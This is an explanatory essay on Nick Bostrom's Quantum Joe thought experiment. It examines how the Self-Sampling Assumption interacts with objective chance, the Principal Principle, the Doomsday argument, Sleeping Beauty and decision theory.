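# Quantum Joe: Nick Bostrom's puzzle about self-sampling and quantum chance

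## What is the Quantum Joe case, and why does self-sampling make Joe expect a zero?

Quantum Joe is a thought experiment about how to weigh the known chance of an event against a fact about one's own place in history. Joe is the only observer in the universe. He has a device with a one-in-ten chance of printing a zero, and he has arranged for ten thousand copies of himself to be created if it prints anything else. In *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* (2001), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that self-sampling, a rule that looks harmless in simpler cases, commits Joe to being nearly certain that he will see a zero.

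Bostrom presented an early version of the paper on 6 November 1998, at a London conference on the Doomsday argument, which reasons about human extinction in the same way that Joe reasons about his case. Its working titles, which he lists on the Anthropic Preprint Archive's page *The Doomsday Argument*, included "The Doomsday Argument: One Step Nearer the Edge". Much of the material went into his doctoral thesis, *Observational Selection Effects and Probability* (2000), but the thesis chapter has only the companion cases, not Joe's. Joe's case appears in the version that *Synthese* published in June 2001 and, almost word for word, in chapter 9 of Bostrom's book *Anthropic Bias* (2002).

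### Reasoning as if one were a random observer

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) is the rule that an observer should set their credences as if they were a random sample from all the observers in their reference class. The reference class is the set of observers from which they treat themselves as drawn, and the resulting credences depend a good deal on who belongs to it.

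To support SSA, Bostrom imagines a dungeon with a hundred prisoners, each in his own cell. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red, and no prisoner can see the outside of his own. Most people agree that each prisoner should be 90% confident that his cell is blue. If they all bet on blue, ninety win. In *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, the fourth chapter of the book, Bostrom adds that if the prisoners shared any other credence, they would be open to a set of bets that they were collectively certain to lose. The prisoners may have drawn lots for their cells or lived in them since the beginning of the universe. Either way, the answer is still 90%, so long as they know nothing that would reveal the colour.

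Cosmology also provides an argument for SSA. Suppose the universe is so large that every possible observation occurs somewhere. Then every theory of such a universe implies that somebody sees what astronomers see, so none can fail merely by implying that nobody does. Bostrom points out that cosmologists still test these theories all the time, and SSA explains how they can. Under SSA, a theory does badly if only a tiny fraction of its observers would see what we see. Rejecting SSA altogether would mean losing this explanation.

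In the dungeon, everybody knows how many prisoners there are. Problems arise when the number of observers is uncertain, as in a case Bostrom calls the Incubator. A mindless machine creates one observer in cell 1 of an otherwise empty dungeon, then tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the machine stops, and if it lands heads, the machine creates one observer in each of cells 2 to 100. You wake in a cell, knowing all this but not your cell number, and your credence in tails is 50%. Then you step outside and find that you were in cell 1.

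On tails you were bound to be in cell 1, because there was nowhere else to be. On heads, by SSA, the probability was only 1 in 100. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a credence on new evidence, then gives

P(tails | cell 1) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 100/101, or about 99%.

The number on your door seems to be evidence about how the coin fell, even though the coin was fair. Any number from 2 to 100 would have proved heads. Since finding one of those numbers would raise your credence in heads, finding number 1 has to lower it, or your credences are inconsistent. Bostrom gives this argument for a smaller version of the case with two rooms, and it seems right. SSA determines how much your credence should drop.

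The step from here to Joe is open to doubt, because the person in the Incubator starts out ignorant of his position and then learns it, whereas Joe has always known who and where he is. A reader could accept the 99% and still hold that SSA applies only to people who have been ignorant of their position. Bostrom rejects that reading because it would leave SSA as little more than a restricted principle of indifference (the rule that one should spread credence evenly over possibilities one cannot tell apart). On his reading, SSA fixes the probability of having a certain position given a certain kind of world, even for people who have always known their position. He compares the observer to a ball drawn from an urn that holds either one numbered ball or a hundred. The ball is still a random draw after somebody has read its number. The comparison is a fair account of what SSA means, but it does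 little to persuade anyone who doubts that an observer resembles a drawn ball.

The Doomsday argument also depends on the stronger reading. An observer's birth rank is his place in the order in which all observers come to exist. If humans are the only observers, yours is roughly 60 billionth. That rank is a thousand times more probable if 200 billion humans will ever live than if 200 trillion will, so learning your rank raises a 5% credence in the smaller total to 98%.

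Bostrom uses the universal reference class, which contains every intelligent observer, past, present and future, in order to test it. *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, the book chapter that contains Quantum Joe, is meant to clear the way for a theory with a more flexible reference class. The consequences described here are therefore ones he draws from SSA in its unrestricted form, and he finds some of them repugnant.

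### Adam and Eve

Three stories lead up to the Quantum Joe case. In each, Adam and Eve are the first two people, and they know for certain that if they have a child, they will have billions of descendants.

In Serpent's Advice, a serpent tells Eve that she can sleep with Adam without worrying about pregnancy. If she conceives, she and Adam will have been the first two people out of billions, which is extremely improbable, whereas their position is guaranteed if she doesn't. Starting from even odds, Bayes's theorem puts the risk of pregnancy below one in a billion. The result stays the same when Bostrom gives Eve excellent medical statistics, gathered from human drones too damaged to count as observers, so she appears to have precognition.

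In Lazy Adam, a more extreme case, Adam is tired of hunting, so he and Eve resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning. Suppose the ordinary probability of such a deer is one in ten thousand, and that two billion people will eventually exist if no deer comes. Under SSA, Adam then has only about a one in a hundred thousand chance of not seeing the deer. He can confidently wait for it, and he seems to have summoned it by an act of will, which would be psychokinesis.

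In Eve's Card Trick, Adam shuffles a pack of cards in the morning. Later, Eve decides that she wants the top card to have been the queen of spades, and the couple resolve to have a child unless it is. They can now be nearly certain that the top card is the queen, even though the order of the pack was fixed before Eve chose a card. This looks like backward causation as well as psychokinesis.

The trick gets expensive with repetition. If Adam wants a deer on each of ten mornings, Bostrom calculates, he must be ready to produce about 10^40 descendants. (For two mornings Bostrom gives a minimum on the order of ten million, which looks like a slip for a hundred million. Two deer in a row have a probability of one in a hundred million, and ten million descendants would bring Adam's credence only to about 5%.)

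### Joe and his device

In all three stories, the starting probability is somebody's estimate of how fertile Eve is, how common lame deer are, or how well Adam shuffles. In Bostrom's last case, that probability comes from fundamental physics.

Joe, an amateur scientist, has established that he is the only observer the universe has contained so far. He builds a quantum device that prints a single digit, with a one in ten chance for each, and connects it to a machine he has built that can make ten thousand clones of him. If the device prints anything other than a zero, the machine makes the clones. If it prints a zero, the machine is destroyed, and too little material remains for Joe to reproduce in any other way, so he will be the only observer who ever exists. Joe knows all of this. He also knows that quantum physics gives the correct chances for his device, and that interpretations of quantum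 mechanics on which every outcome happens in some branch are false.

The 10% is thus an objective chance, the probability that the physical laws give to an outcome, whatever anyone believes. Joe's evidence is that his birth rank is 1. If the device is going to print a zero, the total number of observers is one and Joe was certain to be first. If it is going to print something else, the total is 10,001, and by SSA the probability of being first among them is 1/10,001. So

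P(zero | Joe is first) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/10,001) ≈ 0.9991.

Bostrom says only that Joe's credence in a zero is close to 1, but his numbers give 99.91%. Joe starts with odds of 9 to 1 against a zero. His birth rank multiplies the odds of a zero by 10,001, so he ends with odds of about 1,111 to 1 in favour.

The answer depends on how many clones the machine would make. With k clones the formula reduces to (k + 1) / (k + 10):

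| Clones made unless the device prints a zero | Joe's credence in a zero |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 18% |
| 8 | 50% |
| 80 | 90% |
| 890 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 99.91% |

The device is the same in every row, yet Joe could raise his confidence in a zero from 50% to 90% by changing a setting on a different machine, which starts only after the digit is out.

The same reasoning applies to outcomes less likely than a single zero. Suppose Joe runs the device several times and sets it up so that the clones appear unless every run gives a zero. For two runs, the chance of all zeros is 1 in 100, and Joe's credence in that outcome is 99%. For three runs, the chance is 1 in 1,000, and he should still be about 91% confident. For four, the improbability of the zeros and the number of clones almost exactly cancel, so his credence is 50%. For five, it falls to 9%, which is still about nine thousand times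 the objective chance. Ten thousand clones can offset odds of about ten thousand to one, so Joe would need more clones to offset longer odds.

John Leslie, who accepts the Doomsday argument, would probably not agree that Joe should expect a zero. He told Bostrom that Eve should not dismiss the risk of pregnancy, because SSA works smoothly only where the relevant part of the future is already as good as determined. Bostrom disagrees that determinism matters. He adds that we can in any case judge SSA by what it would imply for an Eve who knew her world was deterministic. That second reply doesn't work for Joe, who knows that his digit is truly random, so his case requires settling whether determinism matters.

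### Why each stipulation is there

Most of the story's many conditions are there to make the total number of observers depend on the digit. Bostrom remarks in the Preprint Archive that strange things start to happen only when the competing hypotheses differ in how many observers they imply.

Joe has to be alone because other people would dilute the effect. In an appendix to the thesis, Bostrom works out what SSA implies for a bookmaker who exists however a fair coin lands, when heads creates ten people and tails creates one. With nobody else in the world, the bookmaker's credence in heads is about 15%. Adding ten outsiders, who also exist either way, raises it to 36%, and as their number grows it approaches 50%. The same algebra applies to Joe. If a hundred other observers exist whatever the device does, his credence in a zero falls from 99.91% to about 92%. With ten thousand it is 18%, and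 with a million it is within a tenth of a percentage point of the physical 10%. SSA with the universal reference class counts everyone who will ever live, so a civilisation that evolves a billion years after Joe's death would dilute the effect just as much as one that exists during his lifetime.

The shortage of materials also matters, because it keeps the population small if the digit is zero. If Joe could see a zero and then raise ten thousand children, the world would hold 10,001 observers either way, and his being first would be no evidence about the digit. Even ninety-nine descendants after a zero would cut his credence in that outcome to 92%.

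Bostrom does not say why the puzzle requires many-worlds interpretations to be false. If they were true, the device would print every digit, each in its own branch. The clones would exist in nine kinds of branch and be missing from the tenth, whatever digit Joe saw. The total population would therefore no longer depend on the outcome, and his birth rank would give him no reason to expect one digit over another.

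The clones must also belong to Joe's reference class, even though they do not exist yet. Bostrom supports a class that stretches across time with an example of Leslie's, in which three people receive emeralds in one century and five thousand others receive them in a much later one. Somebody who has an emerald and does not know the date should bet on the later century. The number of people in that example is fixed, so it supports only the claim that the class stretches across time. Rocks must stay out of the class. When Bostrom replaces the second observer in the Incubator with a rock, the credence in heads remains one half. Likewise, if Joe's machine produced ten thousand rocks, his credence in a zero should be 10%. Clones are the safest choice, since it would be odd to count Joe as an observer and leave out his exact copies. The calculation also assumes that the Self-Indication Assumption,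 the rule that one's existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist, is false.

Joe's near-certainty of a zero depends on his being alone. If there were a thousand Joes, each with his own cloning machine and an independent device, about nine hundred of the devices would print something other than a zero, and the world would end up with about nine million observers whatever any one device printed. For any one Joe, the expected total would be about 8,992,000 if his own device printed a zero and about 9,002,000 if it printed another digit. His early birth rank would therefore favour a zero by a factor of only about 1.001, compared with 10,001 for the solitary Joe, and his credence in a zero would be 10.01%. The thousand Joes would be well calibrated as a group, since about a hundred of them would see a zero. If each reasoned like the solitary Joe instead, about nine hundred would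 be almost certain of a zero and then see another digit.

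## Could Joe really influence the quantum device?

Bostrom denies that SSA gives Joe any control over the quantum device, even though Joe can raise his confidence in a zero by setting the cloning machine to make more copies. He gives the argument in full for Lazy Adam, who expects a wounded deer because he has resolved to have a child if none comes, and then says in one sentence that the same reflections apply to Joe. Most of them do, but Bostrom relies on a fact about Adam's world that has no counterpart in Joe's.

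### Why Adam has no power over the deer

Bostrom would accept that Adam had paranormal powers if deer turned up on exactly those mornings when Adam formed his intention, and this went on for long enough. But he denies that SSA gives us any reason to think this would happen. SSA does give Adam reason to expect deer, but Adam could be perfectly rational and still be wrong.

An intelligent onlooker outside Adam's reference class could know everything Adam knows except the indexical facts, such as "I am one of the first two humans". This onlooker would put the probability of a deer coming at the ordinary one in ten thousand, whatever Adam has resolved. The two disagree because they have different information. The story doesn't settle who is right, since it fits both worlds where the deer comes and worlds where it doesn't.

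Bostrom supposes that Adam really existed and asks what would have happened if he had tried his scheme. On a simplified version of David Lewis's account of counterfactuals, the answer depends on the closest possible world in which Adam forms the intention, where closeness is a matter of similarity to our world in laws of nature and in history up to that moment. In our world no deer was about to limp past the cave, and under our laws of nature intentions cannot steer animals. For deer to appear when Adam intended, they would have to start out in different places, and if the pattern were striking enough to count as causation, the laws would have to be different too. So in the closest world Adam waits and no deer comes.

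Adam can follow this reasoning but can't use it, because he doesn't know that many people will be born after him. If he did know, his credence that a deer will come would drop to zero, since those people could exist only if no deer came.

It is still puzzling that Adam expects a deer once he forms his intention, since all he learns is what he has chosen. Bostrom replies that a choice can indicate an outcome without causing it, as a falling barometer indicates rain.

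### Which steps carry over to Joe

We know how Adam's scheme would have turned out because we are among the later people, so Bostrom can say that Adam's expectation is false. We can't say the same of Joe's, because the story leaves open whether the device prints a zero. If it does, there are no later people, and otherwise there are ten thousand clones who know that it printed something else. From outside, we can say only that Joe's expectation has a 90% chance of being false.

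Lewis's test also gives a different result. A world where the device prints a zero and a world where it prints a seven can share their whole history up to that moment, and the same quantum laws allow both, so neither is closer to the actual world. It is therefore not true that the device would have printed something other than a zero if Joe had connected the machines. We can say only that it would have had a 10% chance of printing a zero.

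This still means that Joe has no influence, because the chance is 10% whether or not he connects the machines. The onlooker's probability also remains 10%. The argument is stronger for Joe than for Adam in one respect, because Joe, unlike Adam, can use it himself. He is sure of the physics, so he can be 99.91% confident of a zero while knowing that the connection does nothing to produce one.

Whether Joe should think he can influence the device depends on how sure he is of the physics. Suppose he gives a credence of one in a million to the hypothesis that connecting the machines forces a zero. Under SSA, his being first multiplies the odds of that hypothesis by about ten, which still leaves it very unlikely. But if he connects the machines so that only six zeros in a row will prevent the cloning, and the number of clones is vast, the factor is about a million and he ends up at even odds that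 connecting them forces the zeros. Bostrom concedes in a note that a large enough shift would overturn any confidence in current physics short of certainty.

The barometer comparison is the weakest step. A falling barometer indicates rain because low pressure causes both, but Joe's decision and a zero have no common cause. If an onlooker watched a thousand solitary Joes connect their machines, each in his own world, and another thousand leave theirs unconnected, he would expect about a hundred zeros in each group. The comparison shows that one event can indicate another without causing it, which is all Bostrom strictly needs, but it doesn't explain how Joe's choice could indicate anything.

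*An Argument for the Non-Arbitrary Existence Hypothesis using Anthropic Reasoning* (2020) gives a variant in which influence is clearly impossible. Adam and Eve know pi to only two decimal places and resolve to have a child unless the fifth decimal is a 7. SSA implies that they should be almost certain it is a 7. The digit is actually a 9, and their resolution could not have changed it.

### UN++ and the power to act

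Nobody can go back and be Adam, but Bostrom also describes a scheme that humans might one day carry out. In 2100 an all-powerful and very stable world government, UN++, learns that a series of gamma-ray bursts may damage human settlements. Each burst has a 90% chance of happening. UN++ resolves that for each one that does, it will build enough space colonies to multiply the number of humans who will ever have lived by some factor m. If there are n possible bursts, independent of one another, SSA puts the probability that none happens at

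P(no bursts) = (m / (m + 9))^n.

With ten possible bursts and a factor of 1,000, that probability rises from one in ten billion to about 91%.

An objector can argue against SSA as follows. We have the power to set up UN++ and make it adopt the plan. Given SSA, we have strong reason to think that if we did, the bursts would not happen. SSA therefore implies that we already have power over gamma-ray bursts, which is absurd, so we must reject it.

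Bostrom argues that we may have strong reason to think that if we adopt the plan we will have brought about the failure of the bursts, and strong reason to think that we can adopt it, without having strong reason to think we have the power to make the bursts fail. Both premises are consistent with the claim that, if we don't adopt the plan, it is false that the bursts would have failed had we adopted it. SSA makes the conditional probability that the bursts fail, given that we adopt the plan, high only because our evidence includes our birth rank. Bostrom thinks we may leave birth ranks out of the facts that make a counterfactual true, especially if we want to define causation in terms of counterfactuals.

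UN++ is a better model for Joe than Adam is, because the argument doesn't depend on anyone knowing about later people. Joe can connect the machines, and he should be nearly certain of a zero if he does. But if he leaves them unconnected, it is false that a zero would have come up had he connected them, because the chance of a zero would have been only 10%.

Bostrom's position has an odd, though not contradictory, consequence for UN++. If a long run of coincidences would amount to paranormal causation, UN++ should believe that it has paranormal power if it acts and lacks that power if it doesn't. A single zero raises no such problem, since a one-in-ten event needs no paranormal explanation.

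The astronomer Milan Ćirković argues in *Is Many Likelier Than Few?* (2001) that even if SSA did imply backward causation in the UN++ case, that would be no reason to reject SSA. Backward causation is paradoxical when it lets somebody undo its own cause, as when a time traveller kills his grandfather, and nothing in these cases makes that possible.

### Are the mistaken Joes just unlucky?

If we accept that Adam would have been wrong, a rule that misleads people may still look like a bad one. Bostrom replies that any probabilistic rule will mislead some people in unusual positions, and the first two humans were in a very unusual position. Even in the dungeon, ten of the hundred prisoners lose their bets. He admits that the comparison with Adam and Eve is imperfect, since they know much more than the prisoners and the size of their population is uncertain.

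Across 1,000 alternative worlds, each with one Joe who connects his machines, the device would print a zero in about 100. In the other 900, Joe is almost certain of a zero and wrong. But the 1,000 worlds contain 9,001,000 observers in total, and the mistaken Joes are only about 0.01% of them, so SSA is highly accurate if every observer is counted.

The clones should not count, though, because anyone who knows the setup and knows that he is a clone can deduce that the digit was not a zero. The nine million clones would therefore be right under any sensible rule, including trusting the physical chance until better evidence arrives, whereas the ninety prisoners in blue cells win because they followed SSA. SSA and its rivals lead to different conclusions only for the thousand Joes, and nine out of ten of them would have done better to ignore SSA.

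A defender could change the story so that the clones wake up not knowing whether they are copies. Then everyone has to guess the outcome, SSA gives a 10% chance of a zero, and all but 100 of the nine million people win by betting against it. But the problem returns when the originals learn that they are the originals. All thousand become 99.91% confident of a zero, and 900 of them are wrong.

Joe's 99.91% does match one frequency. If we pick one observer at random from each of the 1,000 worlds, we get a Joe from each of the 100 worlds with a zero, but on average only 0.09 of a Joe from the other 900 combined. So nearly all the Joes we pick are about to see a zero. However, Bostrom says explicitly that SSA does not assume that any such lottery placed us where we are, and without the lottery it is hard to see why the frequency should matter to Joe. The simple count of Joes is not neutral either,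 since it gives each Joe equal weight however crowded his world is, and a defender of SSA can object to that.

Adelstein (2024), in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, thinks Bostrom answers the wrong objection. We would reject a rule that required anyone who felt lucky to be 90% confident that a coin would land heads, because that credence is unreasonable however the coin landed. Adelstein finds Adam's confidence that the deer will appear unreasonable in the same way. This argument appeals to an intuition that someone who accepts SSA can reject.

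### Should Joe connect the machines?

Suppose that a zero would win Joe a prize worth 100, that connecting the machines costs 50, and that he doesn't care whether the clones exist. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Joe can expect 99.91 minus 50, or about 50, if he connects the machines and 10 if he doesn't, so he should connect them. Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects. The chance of a zero is 10% either way, so connecting is worth 10 minus 50, or −40, and he should leave the machines alone.

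Bostrom says much the same about UN++. Non-causal decision theories favour the plan if the bursts would be bad enough, and causal ones reject it if the coincidences would not amount to causation. If the coincidences would amount to causation, the problem becomes "somewhat degenerate". UN++ has to guess whether it can influence the bursts, and its best clue is its own guess about what it will choose, so it should do whatever it expects to do. Joe doesn't face this difficulty because he knows there is no causal link.

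Over many alternative worlds, Joes who connect end up with −40 on average, and Joes who don't end up with 10. Evidential reasoning therefore tends to leave Joe poor, whereas the usual argument for evidential decision theory is that it tends to make people rich. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor puts a million dollars in a box only if it predicts that you will take that box alone and leave a second box containing a thousand. People who reason evidentially take only the first box and usually get the million. SSA may be at fault in Joe's case, since an evidential Joe whose credence in a zero stayed at 10% would keep his money.

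*Anthropic decision theory* (2011) offers a third approach, in which agents use ordinary probabilities and their decisions depend on what they value and on whose choices are linked to theirs. The paper leaves UN++ and Adam and Eve for later work, but it shows that agents who care about average welfare bet as if they accepted SSA, which is relevant to Joe. Suppose the machines are already connected and somebody offers Joe a ticket that pays 1 if the digit is zero. If he cares about average welfare, he would pay up to 0.9991 for the ticket while believing that it has a 10% chance of winning, because a loss in the crowded world is spread over 10,001 people and hardly affects the average. Yet, leaving aside how well the clones' lives would go, he would pay nothing to connect the machines, so he can bet at SSA's odds without thinking that he has any influence.

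### Could anyone be sure enough of the setup?

Joe has to know that the universe contains nobody else and that his cloning machine will work. Bostrom wonders whether anyone could know such things, and whether Adam could even be sure that he wasn't dreaming. He credits Ćirković with suggesting that "coherence gaps" like these make the paradoxes somewhat less troubling. He suspects that more realistic numbers would make the weirdness harder to see without removing it. One can also suppose that the people involved have spent years checking the setup and have several independent lines of evidence for it.

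Joe's case allows a rough test of this reply. Let d be the probability that the cloning machine fails when it should run, which would leave Joe alone whatever the digit. Then

P(zero | Joe is first) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × (d + (1 − d)/10,001)).

If d is 1%, Joe's credence in a zero falls from 99.91% to 92%. If d is 10%, it falls to 53%, and if d is 50%, it falls to 18%, which is still nearly twice the physical chance. So Bostrom is right that an effect remains. But the doubt limits how high the credence can go, however many clones there would be, and the limit is much lower for less likely events. With a 1% doubt about whether his descendants would ever appear, Adam could not be more than about 1% confident of his deer. Joe's credence stays higher because a zero was not very improbable to begin with.

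Ćirković also suggests that, if SSA is valid, something might stop a body like UN++ from ever forming. Bostrom agrees that SSA makes the plan astronomically unlikely to go ahead, because that would require either a string of coincidences or our being among the very first of an enormous population. The effect on Joe is milder. If he would stay alone for ever without the connection, and he initially gives himself a 50% chance of making it, SSA lowers that to about 9%.

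Adelstein finds this as strange as the original result, since it makes people's expectations about their own actions depend on what those actions would lead to. People can also be justified in believing in a setup that isn't real, and they would still need to know what to expect from it. He adds a case that doesn't require anyone to be alone in the universe or own a cloning machine. A device will destroy the world if a random number generator, which picks a number from 1 to 50, comes up 47. Humanity faces few other threats and would otherwise have a long and populous future. Anyone who reasons as Joe does should expect a 47.

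## Can Joe know the chance is 10% and still be almost certain?

Joe knows that a zero has a 10% chance, yet under SSA he is 99.91% confident of a zero. If a gambler had that attitude to a roulette wheel, we would say he had made a mistake. David Lewis turned this judgement into a principle in 1980, and Bostrom tries to show that Joe doesn't break it.

### The Principal Principle

Lewis's Principal Principle requires your credence in an outcome to match its objective chance, if you know that chance and have no inadmissible information. If you know before a toss that the coin is fair, your credence in heads should be 50%. Inadmissible information is evidence about the outcome that goes beyond evidence about its chance. If you glimpse the coin after it lands and think you saw tails, your credence in heads should no longer be 50%, even though the toss was fair. A reliable message from the future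 about the result would also be inadmissible before the toss. Facts about the past are normally admissible. A record of earlier tosses may help you work out the coin's bias, but once you know the bias, the record shouldn't change your credence about the next toss.

Lewis also thought chances depend on the whole pattern of events in a world, including future events, and this caused trouble for his original formula. Suppose a certain kind of atom has a one in two chance of decaying within an hour because about half of all such atoms do. There is then a tiny chance that every such atom will survive its hour from now on. But if that happened, the pattern would be different and the chance would not have been one in two. Anyone who knows the chance can therefore rule this future out, yet under the original formula they should give it some credence.

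Bostrom uses a revised form from the 1990s that removes the contradiction:

P(B | HT) = Ch(B | T)

Here B is a proposition, H is the complete history of the world up to a time t, and T is the complete theory of chance for that world, which contains all its probabilistic laws. P is a rational credence function, and Ch gives the objective chances at t. The right-hand side is conditional on T, so it gives no weight to futures in which T would be false. The correction is negligible for a single digit.

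Let B be the proposition that the device prints a zero, and let t be the moment before Joe starts it. Joe knows the relevant history and quantum physics, so the principle seems to require a credence of about 1/10 in B, but SSA requires a credence of almost 1.

### Bostrom's solution

Bostrom keeps both principles by arguing that Joe has inadmissible information. Joe's knowledge of his own position is indexical, and indexical information can be new even to someone who knows everything else. Bostrom illustrates this with two amnesiacs lost on different floors of a library. They have learned every impersonal fact about the world from the books, including that two amnesiacs are lost in the library. When one of them finds a map with an arrow marking his position, he still learns where he is.

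Chances don't reflect indexical information. On Lewis's analysis, they are compact summaries of patterns of local facts, and "I am Joe" is not one of those facts. So if indexical information bears on an outcome, a rational credence may have to differ from the chance. Such information is usually irrelevant, but SSA makes it relevant in Joe's case because the digit determines how many observers there will be. Bostrom concludes that the Principal Principle doesn't apply to Joe, who can therefore accept both the principle and SSA.

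The revised principle fixes P(B | HT), but Joe's own credence is P(B | HTI), where I is his information that he is the first observer. If we set P(B | HT) at 0.1, as the principle requires, and give I the probabilities that SSA assigns to it, the formula gives the familiar 0.9991 for P(B | HTI). A single credence function satisfies both the revised principle and SSA, so Bostrom is right that they don't contradict each other.

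However, P(B | HT) is the credence of somebody who knows the world's history up to the moment when Joe starts the device, but not whether he is Joe or a clone who doesn't exist yet. People who rely on chances, such as gamblers, usually know who they are and roughly what time it is. Bostrom can say that a gambler should still follow the chances, because the number of observers doesn't depend on her roulette wheel and her position is therefore irrelevant. But then the chance guides her credence only if she can assume that the outcome doesn't affect how many observers there are.

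### Consistent, but reasonable?

Showing that the principles are consistent doesn't show that Joe's credence is reasonable. Someone could consistently treat the fact that today is Tuesday as evidence that a fair coin will land heads. That fact is also indexical, and chances leave it out, but this is no reason to think it bears on the coin. Joe's position bears on the digit only because of SSA, so calling his information inadmissible can't be an independent defence of SSA. Bostrom claims only consistency here. He describes Joe's "second-guessing of quantum physics" as deeply counterintuitive and wants a theory that avoids it.

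The philosopher Robert Northcott presses the intuition with a very similar case. Northcott, in *A Dilemma for the Doomsday Argument*, imagines that a quantum event will come out either Up or Down, with a probability of one half for each, and that Up will destroy the Earth. He objects that the Doomsday argument would make us depart from one half, and so "believe in miracles". (He thinks it would lower our credence in Up. By the calculation that applies to Joe it would raise it, because Up leaves fewer observers. If 60 billion people have been born so far and Down would lead to a total of 10 trillion, our credence in Up should be about 99.4%.)

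The charge of believing in miracles is too strong, because the law allows both results and a person can be confident of Up without expecting a violation. Northcott has a better point about asteroids. Suppose astronomers give one asteroid a 50% probability of hitting the Earth and another a 50% probability of hitting Mars, on equally good evidence. Doomsday reasoning changes the first probability but not the second. Joe would likewise have to treat two identical quantum devices differently. He would have to be 99.91% confident that the one connected to the cloning machine will print a zero, but only 10% confident that an unconnected one beside it will.

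Northcott thinks that a well-established physical probability should replace whatever we believed before, as a revised estimate of 75% for the asteroid would replace the 50%. A defender of SSA can agree, but treat Joe's birth rank as further evidence about the outcome, like a glimpse of a tossed coin, rather than as an earlier belief. The dispute is then about whether being first could be evidence of that kind.

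### How could being first bear on a future event?

There are good reasons to doubt that he can. The history H already includes the fact that the first observer built the device and connected it to the cloning machine. A glimpse of a coin is evidence because what you see depends on how the coin landed. But Joe would be first whatever digit came up, and before he starts the device, nothing has happened that depends on the result.

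*Doomsday and Objective Chance* (Thomas 2021) starts from a version of the Principal Principle, due to Frank Arntzenius and Christopher Meacham, that needs no exception for inadmissible information. It says that if you know the chance of an outcome given your evidence, that chance should be your credence. After you see a coin land tails, the chance of heads given what you have seen is zero, so the principle gives the right answer. But if we describe Joe's evidence impersonally, as the fact that Joe is the first observer, the chance of a zero given that fact is still 10%. Only the first-person part of his evidence, expressed by the word "I", could account for the other 89.91 percentage points of his credence.

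Thomas shows with an example that indexicals can break the link between credence and chance. A fair coin determines which of two twins goes into which of two dark sheds, and then both forget who they are. Whichever twin you are and whichever shed you occupy, there was a 50% chance that you would be in this shed, but you are certain that you are in it. That doesn't help Joe much, though, because "I am in this shed" is an indexical claim and "the device prints a zero" isn't.

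In *Reasoning about the future*, Dieks (2007) argues that our ordinary probability judgements already reflect our place in history. On his view, we are justified in using scientific probabilities to predict an event partly because we know that we are living before it. If so, Joe has already used his position to arrive at 10%. He knows that he is standing in front of a device that hasn't run, and a clone would have no reason to use that figure. Updating on his position again would therefore count the same information twice.

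### Sleeping Beauty on Monday

Lewis himself defended a departure from known chances that closely resembles Joe's. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga popularized in 2000, researchers wake Beauty on Monday and later tell her what day it is. If a fair coin lands heads, she then sleeps through Tuesday. If it lands tails, they erase her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. When she first wakes, she can't tell which day it is. The researchers don't have to toss the coin until Monday night.

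Elga thought that once Beauty knew it was Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2, because the coin was fair and might not have been tossed yet. He inferred that it should be 1/3 when she first woke. In his 2001 reply, Lewis argued that waking gave her no new evidence about the coin, so she should begin with 1/2 for heads, 1/4 for tails and Monday, and 1/4 for tails and Tuesday. Learning that it is Monday removes the last possibility, which gives

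P(heads | Monday) = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3.

Beauty is then two-thirds confident in heads, even though the coin is fair and may not have been tossed yet. Lewis accepted this and said that she had inadmissible information about the future, namely that she is not now in it.

The same move is available for Joe. He knows from his birth rank that he isn't one of the ten thousand clones who will exist if the digit is anything but zero. In that sense his information is about the future, although he was born first in the past. The arithmetic is also the same. If tails led to ten thousand extra awakenings instead of one, Lewis's reasoning would make Beauty 99.99% confident of heads on Monday.

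Beauty's case is easier to accept in one respect, because, like the person in the Incubator, she starts out not knowing her position. To reason as Lewis's Beauty does, Joe has to start from the credences he would have had if he had known the setup but not his own place in it.

Those starting credences matter more than the claim about the future. If Beauty begins with a credence of 1/3 in each possibility, as Elga recommends, then learning that it isn't Tuesday raises her credence in heads from 1/3 to 1/2, which equals the chance. So her credence can match the chance even if the news is about the future. Lewis gets 2/3 because he requires her to match the chance before she knows what day it is.

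### Thomas's alternative

Thomas doubts that anyone can justify Lewis's claim of inadmissibility independently, or fit it into a systematic account. Beauty knows exactly who she is and what day it is on Sunday night, when everyone agrees that her credence in heads should be 1/2, and she knows this again once she learns that it is Monday. It is hard to see why the chance should guide her on Sunday and not on Monday.

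Thomas proposes that chances should guide people whose evidence is fully self-locating, meaning it leaves them at most one position in each possible world. This gives Beauty a credence of 1/2 in heads on Sunday, and 1/2 again after she learns that it is Monday. When she first wakes, the rule applies only indirectly, because she could be in either of two positions if the coin lands tails. If she were told that it was Monday, heads and tails would have to be equally likely, so "heads and Monday" and "tails and Monday" must already have equal credence. If she were told instead that it was either Monday with heads or Tuesday with tails, she would also have just one position in each world, so those two must have equal credence too. All three possibilities therefore get 1/3.

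Thomas doesn't discuss Joe, but he applies the rule to a Doomsday case with the same structure. There is a 50% chance that 100 billion people will ever live and a 50% chance that 100 quadrillion will. You learn that you are the 70 billionth. On Thomas's account, your credence in the smaller total should still be 50%, because exactly one person has that rank either way. Similarly, there is exactly one first observer whatever the digit is, so Joe's credence in a zero should be 10%.

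The cost appears if we imagine someone who knows Joe's setup but not whether he is Joe or a clone. Thomas's rule weights each outcome by the number of positions it contains, so

P(zero | position unknown) = (0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 10,001), or about 1 in 90,000.

Under SSA, this person's credence would be 10% and Joe's would be 99.91%. Each theory matches the chance in one situation but not in the other. Thomas admits that his Doomsday reasoner would have been "ridiculously" confident of the larger total before learning his rank, but replies that knowing nothing about one's own position is a ridiculous state to be in. People who use chances nearly always know a lot about where they are, so a principle about chance should work for them first.

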